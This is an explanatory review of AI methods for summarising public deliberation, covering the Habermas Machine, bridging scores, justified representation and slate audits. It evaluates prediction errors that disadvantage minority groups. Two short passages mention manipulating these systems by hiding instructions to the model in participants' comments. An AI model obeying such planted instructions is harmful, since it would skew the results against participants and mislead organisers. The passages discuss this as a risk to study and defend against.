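Suppose that in the six-person example, the model wrongly predicts Dev's rating of the full closure. Dev wrote that he likes the idea of a quieter street but that his mother must be able to park. The model predicts a 6, but he would give the closure a 2. The process then assigns Dev to the closure with Ana and Ben, places Cara with Elif and Finn, and counts Dev among the best-represented people in town based on the predicted 6.

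BJR still holds in this case because Dev is only one person. It fails when the model makes the same mistake about a whole group. If 20 of 100 participants would accept the closure only with disabled parking, and the model classifies them all as ordinary supporters, the process will assign them to "Close the street to all traffic" and leave their statement off the slate. BJR is meant to protect groups like this. The model's errors about people who share an uncommon view are likely to go in the same direction, so the errors won't cancel out.

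The average error of 0.93 could hide this, since the average would be the same if the model were off by 0.70 for 80 people and by 1.85 for the other 20. Fish and colleagues break down accuracy by the rating a participant gave, but not by how unusual the participant's views were. Their survey data are public, so anyone could check.

The closest evidence comes from research on "digital twins", in which a model receives data about one person and answers new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. If the rating query has the same bias, it will work worst for poorer participants and for those with strong or uncommon convictions.

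*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports more mixed results from testing a survey simulator on 1,392 people. The correlation between the simulator's predictions for individuals and their real answers was 0.37 overall, but 0.29 among independents, 0.22 among liberals and only 0.17 among conservatives. Part of this drop occurs because people within one political camp resemble one another, which leaves less variation to predict. The average error was about the same size in all three groups. The low correlations still matter for a slate, because the simulator was poor at telling one conservative from another, and representing a minority within a political camp depends on that distinction.

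A model predicts a person's answers better when it has more information about that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A model given only someone's demographics reached 74% of that consistency, and one given an interview with them reached 83%. An organiser who asks for reasons and conditions as well as positions gives the model a better chance of detecting where a participant's views differ from what their demographics would suggest.

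In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that models are weak at predicting preferences on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most valuable. The evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, groups of five AI agents discussed questions from real citizens' assemblies, and their opinions were only about a third as diverse as the human participants'. In another, 54 off-the-shelf models answered the assemblies' surveys, and their answers fitted the human pattern of reasoning less well than people's own answers did. These models mostly gave their own opinions. Predicting how someone will rate a statement after reading several hundred words by that person is a different task, and GPT-4o did it fairly well on abortion, a highly contested topic.

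Newer methods also depend on how accurately each individual's views are predicted. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a few simulated people whose answers should represent a whole population. Its guarantee weakens as the prediction error for the worst-predicted person in the pool grows. In tests based on 310 people's views about US campus protests, the method met its fairness standard more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did, but its success rate fell as the number of chosen answers grew from three to ten. The researchers suspect that prediction errors do more damage to the smaller groups that a larger set of answers has to represent. If they are right, the method would serve minorities less well, although a larger set also has more claims to satisfy, which would lower the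 success rate by itself. The tests measured fairness to the simulated people, so they can't show how well the method represented the real people.

An organiser can't assume that a newer model has fixed these errors for the participants who matter most here. GPT-4o is now old, and better models should make fewer errors, but the latest reasoning models did not consistently beat the others in the survey experiment that Flechtner cites.

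Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants would vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a BJR violation. The 20 people who need disabled parking could then overturn a slate that misrepresented them, if one of them had written a statement that included the condition and the others had seen it. The vote would also catch a slate that someone had manipulated by hiding instructions to the model in a comment. It would not help the eight people in the abortion pilot who wanted a time limit, because they would have been too few even if the model had predicted their ratings perfectly.

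## Agreement and representation: common-ground statements and bridging

Generative social choice produces several statements so that each group can have one that fits its views. Other systems look for statements that people who disagree can all accept. Finding common ground is a different goal from showing what participants think, and a text can achieve one without the other.

Suppose the council in the first market street example asks all 100 participants to vote on two statements. Ninety agree with "Test any change for six months before making it permanent", including all 12 who want disabled parking. Only 18 agree with "Close the street only if disabled drivers can still park". The trial statement is good common ground because it is popular and the council could act on it. But it omits the 12 people's main demand, so a council that read only this statement could run the whole trial without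 any disabled parking.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing common-ground statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2023. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
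2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. The system repeats this step to produce several statements.
3. The group members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements.
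5. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. Most came from a crowdsourcing website, but the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. The main results were similar in the assembly.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

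The critiques also helped. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favoured a text they had worked on, the researchers ran another experiment in which participants wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had used the critiques. Participants preferred that version's statements.

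### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to measure the minority's influence on each statement. For every question, they embedded one sentence in favour and one against, and drew a line between the two. They then located each opinion and group statement along that line, and calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that best reproduced the statement's position. If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

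The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the initial statements was also 0.29. Its weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. This is probably because the first draft appealed to the majority, so the minority had more to object to, and the revision incorporated some of its objections.

This is good evidence that the system doesn't simply adopt the majority's side, but weaker evidence that minorities can find their arguments in the text, because the measure captures only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal. A statement such as "Residents see advantages and disadvantages" would probably fall near the middle of the line, which would give the minority a large weight without including any of its reasons. The measure could also miss the permit holders completely. Some of them might answer "somewhat agree" when asked whether the street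 should close, which would place them in the majority. A statement could then omit their condition without changing the minority's weight.

In a more direct test, the researchers asked 155 outsiders to rate statements by the machine and by the human mediators. The raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and captured the majority's perspective better, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority view. They rated only statements written without critiques, so we can't tell from this whether the revisions would have done better.

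Taking part also changed people's opinions. In one experiment, everyone was on the same side in 22.8% of discussions before they began and 38.6% after. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. An organiser who polls people only afterwards would therefore tend to find a smaller minority than there was at the start. Asking for opinions at the start, as this study did, keeps a record of the original minority.

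### Criticisms of the search for consensus

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, and a statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this lets a slim majority override everyone else. The minority's weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so the minority in any particular group is not guaranteed any weight.

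One proposed standard for common-ground statements is the proportional veto core. Under this standard, a group that makes up a share p of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − p of the possible statements to it. For example, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. To find a statement that no group can block, the software draws many candidates from a language model and asks randomly chosen participants, one after another, to strike out their least favourite until only one remains.

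Chooi and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements on each topic, but let each method use only 20 of each. They measured how far a group's case for blocking the chosen statement exceeded the threshold. On abortion, the average excess was under 0.1 percentage points for the veto procedure, 1.1 for the Schulze method, and 8.7 for choosing the statement that the most voters ranked first. The objection to the Schulze method is correct in principle, but the method rarely led to bad choices in these simulations.

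Common-ground statements written by a language model were less reliable. When all the voters were simulated conservatives, statements on abortion that a model wrote from 20 of their opinions exceeded the threshold by 23 points on average, which was worse than the roughly 18 points for an existing statement picked at random. On the other five topics, the model did better than random choice. Chooi and colleagues suspect that training aligns models with the general population, so they predict poorly what a one-sided group would accept.

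The veto protects a group from a statement it strongly dislikes, but not from being left out. A group of 12% of participants could block a statement only if it preferred more than 88% of the alternatives to that statement. The permit holders do not object that strongly to a six-month trial, so they could not block the statement that omits their demand.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the system's developers also acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism for producing diverse candidates, and that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would look for agreement at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters.

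Working in stages could erase a minority or exaggerate it. If 12% of residents want disabled parking and are seated at random, about 72 of the 100 tables will include at least one of them, but they will almost never be a majority at any table. If one person's critique is enough to get disabled parking into a table's statement, it will appear in most of the statements that reach the next stage and look like a majority demand. If one critique isn't enough, it may disappear from nearly all of them. The staged design does leave a statement at every level, so an auditor could find where the demand was lost.

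Volpe raises a more philosophical objection in a 2025 critique that appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal of deliberation. The distinction matters because a system that searches for the most acceptable text can succeed without anyone having answered the minority's reasons.

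A survey of 1,850 Germans, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), found that people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. A common-ground statement can't reflect the views of sceptics who stay away. Participants could also try to manipulate the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how hidden instructions in a submission might amplify one view or suppress another.

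Organisers should not rely on simulated participants to check whether a statement is common ground. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents received the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. The results may differ for political opinions, but the error is large enough to justify asking real participants.

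### Bridging scores

Bridging means favouring statements that win support across groups that usually disagree. Unlike the Habermas Machine, a bridging method usually selects from statements that participants have already written. A simple version divides participants into groups and gives each statement this score:

bridging score = the lowest approval rate in any group

In the market street example, Polis placed the 64 people who broadly supported the closure in one group, leaving 36 outside it. If 58 of the 64 and 32 of the 36 want a six-month trial, the approval rates are 91% and 89%, and the trial scores the lower of the two, 0.89. Twelve of the 64 and six of the 36 support the statement about disabled parking, so it scores 0.17. Other versions multiply the groups' approval rates together, which also penalises a statement that one group rejects.

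X uses bridging to choose which fact-checks to show, and Facebook has used it to rank comments. Comments with support across groups tend to be less toxic and more informative than those that are just popular. But two groups may agree only on something neither cares much about. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine fans of two rival basketball teams who share only an interest in a player who once played for both. A bridging algorithm could fill the page with posts about him.

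Bridging can also exclude a group that is large enough to deserve a place. Revel and colleagues illustrate this with three "red" users, three "blue" users, and a slate of three comments. One red user and one blue user like the same three comments, which each score 1/3 because a third of each group likes them. The other two red users share a favourite that no blue user likes, and the other two blue users share one that no red user likes, so both favourites score 0. The three bridging comments fill the slate, leaving four of the six users without a comment they like. With six users and three places, the quota is two users per place, so both excluded pairs have a valid claim under justified representation (JR).

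Ranking comments by civility can have the same effect. Suppose the only comment that all 22 traders support is "You clowns are killing our shops." A civility classifier, which scores the wording and ignores the votes, would rank it near the bottom. The traders exceed the quota of 20 for a place on a slate of five, but they could end up with no comment on it because of how one of them worded the complaint. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that such classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

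### Adding a guarantee of representation

Revel and colleagues propose choosing the slate with the highest total score among those that satisfy JR. In the example with six users, this slate contains one bridging comment, the two red users' favourite comment and the two blue users' favourite comment. The total score falls from 1 to 1/3. They call the ratio between the two totals, here 3, the price of JR. They prove that the price of JR for a bridging score can be as high as the number of places on the slate, but no higher. The price has no upper limit when the scores come from a classifier that ignores votes.

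Requiring representation lowers the total score much less if participants fall into a few groups and the members of each group all approve some common comment. With eight places and three such groups, an organiser can reserve one place for each group and give the other five to the highest-scoring comments. Those five account for at least five eighths of the total score of the top eight, so the highest total possible without the requirement is at most 8/5, or 1.6, times the total with it.

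Finding the best slate that satisfies JR is computationally hard. As a shortcut, the researchers' software runs greedy approval voting until the slate satisfies JR, then fills the remaining places by score.

The test used ten questions about campus protests, which Americans had discussed in two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question, the software chose eight comments using one of three scores: the number of approvals, a bridging score across left, centre and right, or a text classifier's rating of qualities such as respect, curiosity and reasoning.

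| Score | Slates that met JR anyway | People with nothing on the slate, before | After adding JR | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 50% | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 100% | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

With bridging, enforcing the guarantee lowered the score by about 6% and reduced the share of people with nothing on the slate from 15% to 4%. That trade-off is worthwhile for most organisers. The text classifier's figure of 1.18 is misleading because its slates already satisfied JR on every question, so the loss came from using the greedy shortcut when it wasn't needed. An organiser can avoid this loss by checking the highest-scoring slate first and changing it only if it fails JR.

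The losses from requiring JR were small partly because JR is easy to satisfy. One or two of the eight comments were enough on every question. A stricter rule such as BJR would probably cause larger losses, but Revel and colleagues did not test one. They also relied on Remesh's predicted votes, counting any predicted chance of agreement above 50% as approval. They suspect the predictions may favour longer comments, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

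Justified representation has a practical advantage over bridging because it doesn't require defining the groups in advance. A bridging score across left, centre and right can't detect a conflict between drivers and pedestrians if both groups include people of every political leaning.

### Which selection method does best

Hafid and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on six questions from the same protest discussions, with 105 to 307 participants per question. They called two of the questions controversial because a random slate of five opinions left more than 20% of participants without any opinion they approved of. On the other four, the figure was below 5%.

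They tested slates chosen at random, by approvals, by bridging, by JR and by BJR. They also tested a "diversity" method meant to minimise the coverage gap, the distance from the slate to the opinion it covers least well. Their own method, DiverseBJR, fills the slate under BJR but avoids opinions with similar voting patterns where possible. They had GPT-4.1 mini choose slates too, but left it out of the main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer opinions than requested.

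Besides the coverage gap, the study measured the share of participants not represented on the slate, overall and for the median political group. "Consensus" was the highest bridging score of any selected opinion, and "redundancy" was the share of the slate made up of superfluous near-duplicates. If three of the five opinions on a slate are versions of the same one, two are superfluous and redundancy is 0.4.

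| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Moderate consensus | Often no better than random at representing participants; largest coverage gap |
| Bridging | Highest consensus | Usually represents fewer participants than JR or BJR |
| Diversity | Smallest coverage gap, least redundancy | No guarantee for any group |
| DiverseBJR | Represents the most participants on slates of two or three | Less consensus than bridging; weaker coverage on longer slates when most people agree |

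These results mostly concern the controversial questions, where the choice of method matters most. No method did best on everything, and the ranking changed with the length of the slate. On somewhat longer slates, the diversity method sometimes represented more people than JR or BJR.

The redundancy results need some caution because the paper treats two opinions as near-duplicates if their distance is at most 0.8. Taken literally, this threshold would count two opinions as near-duplicates even if 80% of participants voted differently on them.

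The researchers repeated the comparison with data from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly, using 174 sets of votes from groups of five. Members of each group had voted on all of one another's opinions, so the software didn't have to predict anything. On slates of two or more, JR and BJR again did better than counting approvals. The public data don't include political leanings, so the researchers couldn't test bridging. The evidence that JR represents more people than bridging therefore comes only from the protest discussions, where only two questions were controversial.

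When the slate had room for only one opinion, choosing the one with the most approvals represented participants best. This is because the most approved opinion always leaves the fewest people without one they approve of, though Hafid and colleagues call the result unexpected. JR barely constrains a slate of one, because the quota is then the whole group, so the researchers' JR method picks an opinion at random unless everyone approves of the same one.

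### When a decision needs one text

Some documents, such as contracts, peace agreements and jury verdicts, can't have a separate version for each side. Tessler and colleagues argue that people have to agree on something before they can act together. They add that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they haven't resolved. In the market street example, such a statement might read, "Most of us want the street closed, some of us fear for the shops, and a few of us need to park there."

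Supporters of consensus also worry that a list of opposing views could harden divisions, because a resident who sees the town presented as two camps may feel obliged to join one. The Habermas Machine study offers some evidence on this. In one experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without ever seeing a common statement. Their level of agreement didn't change, so seeing a range of opinions didn't drive them apart. In the groups that used the machine, agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average.

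An organiser who wants to promote agreement therefore has good reason to publish a common-ground statement, but that doesn't justify withholding the other results. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis's maps of disagreement as complementary to the Habermas Machine's single statements, and a council could print both kinds of result on one page. It could report that 90 of 100 participants want a six-month trial, and below that list the main positions with the number of people who hold each, including the twelve who would accept the closure only with disabled parking. The council would then know to provide disabled parking during the trial.

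The organiser should choose and check the slate without counting the common-ground statement. A statement that 90 of 100 people support, even a vague slogan, would make any slate of five that includes it satisfy justified representation (JR).

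## Auditing a finished slate for overlooked groups

An organiser can test a slate for representation without knowing how it was produced, using only an estimate of how well each item, on or off the slate, would serve each participant. De and colleagues built such an audit for deliberations on Stanford's online platform, where a moderator picks seven to eleven questions for an expert panel from as many as 293. They used it to compare the moderators' choices with an optimisation program's selections and with questions written by GPT-4o.

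### Measuring representation when support is a matter of degree

When participants simply agree or disagree, the check for justified representation (JR) counts, for each missing statement, the supporters who have nothing on the slate. Utilities have no built-in line between supporting a question and not supporting it, so De and colleagues try every possible line. They assume that a participant is as satisfied with a slate as with the question on it that suits them best:

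v_i(W) = the highest utility u_i(q) among the questions q on the slate W

A slate overlooks a group if there is a missing question q and a threshold τ such that every member gives q a utility above τ, but gives every question on the slate τ or less. The score is then:

JR value = size of the largest overlooked group ÷ (n/k)

The score is the size of the largest overlooked group divided by the quota. At 0.5, that group is half the quota, and at 1 or more, the slate fails justified representation (JR). De and colleagues adapted the score from *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025), which studied Scottish local elections. Groups large enough to trigger the usual guarantee were rare in those elections, so a pass meant little, but a graded score could still separate better results from worse ones.

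Suppose six residents can together ask a traffic engineer two questions about the market street, so the quota is three residents per question. The moderator picks one question about cleaner air and one about bus routes, and leaves out one about disabled parking and one about deliveries.

| | Air (on slate) | Buses (on slate) | Best on slate | Parking (missing) | Deliveries (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
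| Gita | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hugo | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Iris | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Jack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Kemi | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Leo | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Iris, Jack and Kemi all score the parking question above a threshold of 0.5 and nothing on the slate above it. No other threshold yields a larger group. For deliveries, the largest group is Kemi and Leo. The JR value is therefore 3/3, or 1, and the slate fails. If the moderator replaces the bus question with the parking question, the largest overlooked group is Kemi and Leo, and the value falls to 0.67.

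Hugo would also prefer the parking question, which he gives 0.8, to the bus question, which he gives 0.7, but the audit doesn't count him with the other three. Kemi gives parking 0.6, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.6 if the group is to include Kemi, and Hugo's score for the bus question is already above that. The audit can therefore miss an improvement that many people would welcome if some of them are already fairly well served.

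De and colleagues also considered adding up each participant's utilities for all the questions on the slate instead of taking only the highest. This made JR trivial to satisfy, because a participant rarely values one missing question more than the seven or more on the slate combined.

### How sorting speeds up the audit

Only the values in the "best on slate" column need checking as thresholds, because between two neighbouring values in that column, the lowest threshold always gives the largest group. The simple algorithm takes each missing question, tries each participant's value from that column as the threshold, and counts the people who qualify. With m questions and n participants, this takes about m × n² comparisons, or 25 million for 293 of each.

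A faster algorithm uses the fact that each participant counts only within one range of thresholds, from their satisfaction with the slate up to just below their utility for the missing question. For the parking question, the ranges are 0.4 to 0.9 for Iris, 0.7 to 0.8 for Hugo, 0.5 to 0.7 for Jack, and 0.3 to 0.6 for Kemi. The size of the largest overlooked group is the largest number of ranges that overlap at one point.

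To find it, the software sorts the participants by both numbers and moves the threshold down from the top. The software adds each person when the threshold drops below their utility for the missing question, and removes them when the threshold drops below their satisfaction with the slate. Iris joins first, then Hugo. Jack joins as Hugo leaves. Kemi joins next, which brings the count to three, and after that people only leave.

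This needs one pass per question, so sorting takes most of the time, and the total number of steps grows with m × n log n. For the session with 293 questions, that is roughly 700,000 steps. Either algorithm can audit one slate quickly, but the faster one is useful for comparing hundreds of slates while the participants wait for the panel to start.

### Inferring preferences from one question

The participants in these deliberations never rated the slates, so De and colleagues had to estimate their utilities. For each question, they used the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the participant's own question. Someone who asked where disabled drivers would park should get a high utility for a question about parking permits and a low one for a question about air quality. More elaborate predictions would need information about participants that organisers rarely have, and would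 be harder to explain to a moderator.

To check the method, the researchers used a public dataset of question pairs from Quora, which people had labelled as having the same or different meanings. They tested three embedding models: one from OpenAI, a small open model called MiniLM, and a version of Qwen3. Given one pair with the same meaning and one with different meanings, each model scored the matching pair as more similar about 87% of the time.

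That is a respectable result, but the Quora test is an easier task than the audit. Most panel questions don't duplicate a participant's own question, so the audit requires judging which of two different questions would serve the participant better, which the Quora test doesn't measure. Embeddings can also place opposed views close together.

De and colleagues also tested whether slates chosen using one model would pass an audit using the other two. For each session, the optimisation program chose the slate of participants' questions with the lowest JR value under one model, and they audited it with the others. Every slate passed. The worst value was 0.86, for a slate chosen with MiniLM and audited with Qwen3. Random slates averaged more than 1 under all three models in every session, so the passes were not automatic.

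The optimised slates lost some of their advantage when the model changed. Across the 12 sessions, their average JR value was 0.37 when calculated with the model used to choose them and 0.54 with the other two. De and colleagues report this check for the optimised and random slates, but not for the moderators' or GPT-4o's slates.

### Twelve sessions from three deliberations

The audited sessions came from three events. In June 2023, a national sample of Americans discussed reforms such as ranked-choice voting. The other two events were Community Forums run with Meta. The first, in October 2023, was about AI chatbots and had participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The second, in October 2024, was about AI agents and had participants from Brazil, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

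For each session, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the participants' questions in a shuffled order and had it write a slate of the required length, repeating this 100 times. They instructed it to write specific, concise questions in the style of the originals and to avoid generic ones. All the JR values below use OpenAI's embeddings.

| Session | Questions proposed | Places | Moderator | Optimised selection | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of 100 |
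|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reform | 57 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 2. Reform | 57 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3. Reform | 54 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 4. Reform | 56 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 5. Reform | 48 | 7 | 1.02 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.58 |
| 6. Reform | 50 | 7 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 7. Reform | 65 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 8. Reform | 61 | 8 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
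| 9. Chatbots | 293 | 11 | 2.23 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| 10. Chatbots | 272 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| 11. AI agents | 164 | 8 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 12. AI agents | 175 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The moderators' slates failed JR in six of the 12 sessions. Three of these failures (sessions 3, 5 and 8) were as narrow as possible. In session 3, for example, the quota was 6.75 and the overlooked group had seven questions, so the slate would have passed if the group had had one fewer. A different embedding model could easily reverse results this close.

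The other three failures were more serious. In session 9, the overlooked group contained about 60 of the 293 questions, more than twice the quota. In all three cases, the moderator's slate also scored worse than the average random slate.

The scoring may be unfair to the moderators in sessions 6 and 9, where they did worst. In five sessions, including these two, moderators sometimes read out several similar questions together. De and colleagues counted only one question from each set, then averaged the results over all the possible choices. The panel heard the whole set, and an extra question can't lower participants' satisfaction, so the full slate would have scored the same or better. Moderators also had to consider other things, such as whether the experts could answer a question.

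GPT-4o did better than the moderators overall, but less reliably than De and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they write that the generated slates "consistently outperform existing human-driven processes". The average GPT-4o slate was clearly better than the moderator's in eight sessions and clearly worse in one, session 10. The differences in the other three were small enough to be chance, with GPT-4o ahead in sessions 5 and 12 and behind in session 7. The average GPT-4o slate also failed JR in sessions 5, 9 and 10, so an organiser who makes a single request can easily get a slate that fails. A newer model might do better, but the study tested only GPT-4o.

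The optimised selections of participants' own questions scored between 0.24 and 0.53. They beat the average GPT-4o slate every time, with the largest leads in sessions 9, 10 and 11. Generated questions read better, because the selected ones vary in length and style and some contain several questions. Finding the best selection can also take too long for a live event. But an organiser who has time to run the program can get strong representation from participants' own words, which participants may also trust more.

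### Choosing the best of many slates

GPT-4o's results improved greatly when De and colleagues kept only the slate with the lowest JR value out of the 100 for each session. These best slates scored between 0.28 and 0.58, satisfied JR in every session, and always had a lower JR value than the moderator's slate. In session 1, the largest overlooked group had six questions under the moderator's slate and three under the best GPT-4o slate. Compared with the optimised selections, the best GPT-4o slates had a lower value in three sessions, the same value in three and a higher one in six, including all four sessions with more than 150 questions.

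This works because the model writes a different slate each time and an audit takes little compute. If only one slate in 20 is very good, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 100 attempts have a 99% chance. The method can therefore work even if the model can't apply JR and its average slate isn't representative. It would also work for slates from several models, or for a mixture of generated and selected questions, which De and colleagues suggest for future research.

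An audit can mislead if the organiser grades the slate with the same imperfect measure used to choose it. Suppose 100 slates are equally good, and their scores differ only because of errors in the embeddings, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best score would still be about 0.25 above the average. The more slates an organiser generates, the more likely it is that such errors raised the winning score.

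The JR value of the optimised slates rose from 0.37 to 0.54 when the embedding model changed, which gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. The slates kept most of their advantage over random slates, which averaged well over 1. The best-of-100 slates may hold up equally well, but that would need checking. An organiser can choose the slate with one embedding model and report the JR value from another, though this would still miss errors that all embedding models share.

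The program's "optimal" selection is only approximately optimal, because the program checked similarity thresholds in steps of 0.01. In session 8, its selection scored 0.53 with OpenAI's embeddings, while selections made for the other two models scored 0.39 with the same embeddings.

### Budgets that show which views a selection neglects

The JR value describes only the largest overlooked group. A method from *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* gives a figure for every participant. Like the method of equal shares, it treats participants as buyers of the items on the slate, but it starts with the finished slate and calculates how much money each person must have had for that slate to be the result.

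Each item on the slate costs one coin, which its supporters pay between them. Participants may have unspent money, but the supporters of any item left off the slate can't have more than one coin remaining in total, or they could have bought it. If a participant's budget is below the equal share of k/n coins, that is a sign that the slate under-represents them.

Many sets of budgets can explain the same slate. The simplest way to choose one, Equal Split, divides the cost of each item equally among its supporters, then adds unspent money to the smallest budgets as far as the rules allow. In the earlier example, 100 residents voted on proposals for the town centre, and the slate contained the five most popular: the street closure, wider pavements and three bus improvements. Each resident's equal share is 5/100, or 0.05 coins.

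| Participants | Spent per person | Unspent per person | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 bus passengers | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 |
| 40 pedestrians | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 15 disabled drivers | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 22 traders | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Only the traders fall below the equal share. There are just 15 disabled drivers, so each can have more unspent money while the group still can't afford its proposal. The budgets also show that the bus passengers have the most influence, which the JR value of 1.1 would not show.

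The researchers tried the method on a summary of the Bowling Green comments. The summary contained ten of the 75 comments, selected by latent semantic analysis, a text-analysis technique from 1990. They treated each comment as a participant who approved of every comment similar enough to it, and set the cut-off so that about a fifth of all pairs qualified. They also sorted the comments into topics by hand, but the budget method did not use these labels.

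| Topic | Share of comments | Share of summary | Average budget (equal share: 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% | 0.27 |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% | 0.29 |

These budgets come from Equal Split. Infrastructure and transit had the lowest average budget of any topic, though only slightly below the equal share. Anyone with the topic labels could have seen more quickly that the summary left out a fifth of the comments. The budgets are more useful for finding neglected views when nobody has labelled the comments, or within a broad topic. Here they pointed to requests for better traffic flow and for better internet and cable television.

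The choice of budget method can determine whether an audit detects neglect. A method that makes budgets as equal as possible gave every Bowling Green comment at least 0.18 coins, so it did not detect the neglect. The researchers' preferred method, Continuous Phragmén, in which participants earn and spend money gradually, gave infrastructure and transit the same low average as Equal Split.

The researchers also tested all three methods on artificial elections in which some voters had more weight than others. The budgets correlated strongly (above 0.7) with these hidden weights in 73% of elections with Equal Split, 65% with Continuous Phragmén, and 37% with the method that seeks equal budgets. An organiser could reasonably start with Equal Split, which is also the easiest to explain. However, the Bowling Green example is one small test, and the researchers report that some of the inferred approvals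 looked wrong.

### Groups that a passing slate can still miss

A slate that passes De and colleagues' audit can still overlook a sizeable group, because JR protects only groups that reach the quota. The moderator's slate in session 10 passed with a JR value of 0.83 but overlooked a group of about 25 questions, or 9% of the total. Organisers should therefore publish the JR value rather than just the pass, or preferably the size of the overlooked group and the question its members would have preferred.

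The audit also compares the slate only with questions that participants proposed. Suppose some residents ask about wheelchair users, others about delivery vans, and others about ambulances. The question "Who may still drive in after the closure?" might serve them all well, but if nobody proposed it, the audit can't show that it is missing. Adding the questions from all 100 generated slates to the list of alternatives would make the test stricter with little extra work. It still wouldn't cover every question someone could write, whereas the guarantee in generative social choice is meant to.

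This audit lets one question represent any number of participants, so vague questions may score too well. The optimised slate for session 1 includes a question about how to change the system "to benefit all Americans", which is loosely related to almost everything the participants asked. Balanced justified representation (BJR) would limit how many people each question can represent, but De and colleagues leave auditing it to future research.

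In the optimisation program, each "voter" is a question rather than a person. The forum on AI agents had 911 participants, according to Gelauff and colleagues, but its two audited sessions contained only 164 and 175 questions, so most participants had no question in the data. On the current platform, everyone in a small group can propose a question, and the group then votes to send two to the panel. If one person in each of 30 groups asks about disabled access and loses the vote, none of those 30 questions reaches the panel's list, and an audit of the list would not detect the omission. An organiser can avoid this by auditing the final slate against every question that participants proposed.

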